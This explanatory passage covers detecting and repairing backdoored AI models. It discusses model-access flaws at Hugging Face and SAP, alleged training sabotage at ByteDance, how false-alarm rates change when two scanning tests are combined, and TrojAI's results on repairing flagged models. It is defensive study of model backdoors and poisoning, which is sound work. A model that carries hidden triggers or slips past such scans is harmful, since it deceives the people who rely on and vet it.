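The incidents described here from outside the laboratory involved access to models. Researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in Hugging Face, a large public repository, and in an AI platform run by the software company SAP. At Hugging Face, they could reach other people's private models, which an attacker might then have altered. At ByteDance, an intern allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing code. None of these incidents involved a hidden trigger that a scan had found.

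A second test can raise the share of alarms that are true. Reese and colleagues suggest screening with weight analysis, which is fast, then running trigger inversion on the models it flags. If the second test catches 90% of compromised models and flags 2% of clean ones, independently of the first, about 8.6 true alarms and 4 false ones remain, so 68% of the alarms are true. But the tests may not be independent, because both can flag a clean model with a strong natural weakness. If the second test also flagged half of the first test's false alarms, 100 false alarms would remain and only 8% of the alarms would be true.

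A user could try to repair every flagged model instead of rejecting it. TrojAI tested repair in separate rounds. It scored each compromised model by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success rate that the repair removed by the share of normal performance that survived. It scored clean models on normal performance alone. Damage to clean models matters most here, because about 200 of the 209 models are clean. In a round on image classifiers, pruning left clean models with an accuracy of 51%. A method that corrects suspicious activations while the model runs left them with 98%, but its designers had trained it on 288 labelled classifiers of the same kind. Someone scanning a public collection of generators would first have to build a comparable set of labelled models.
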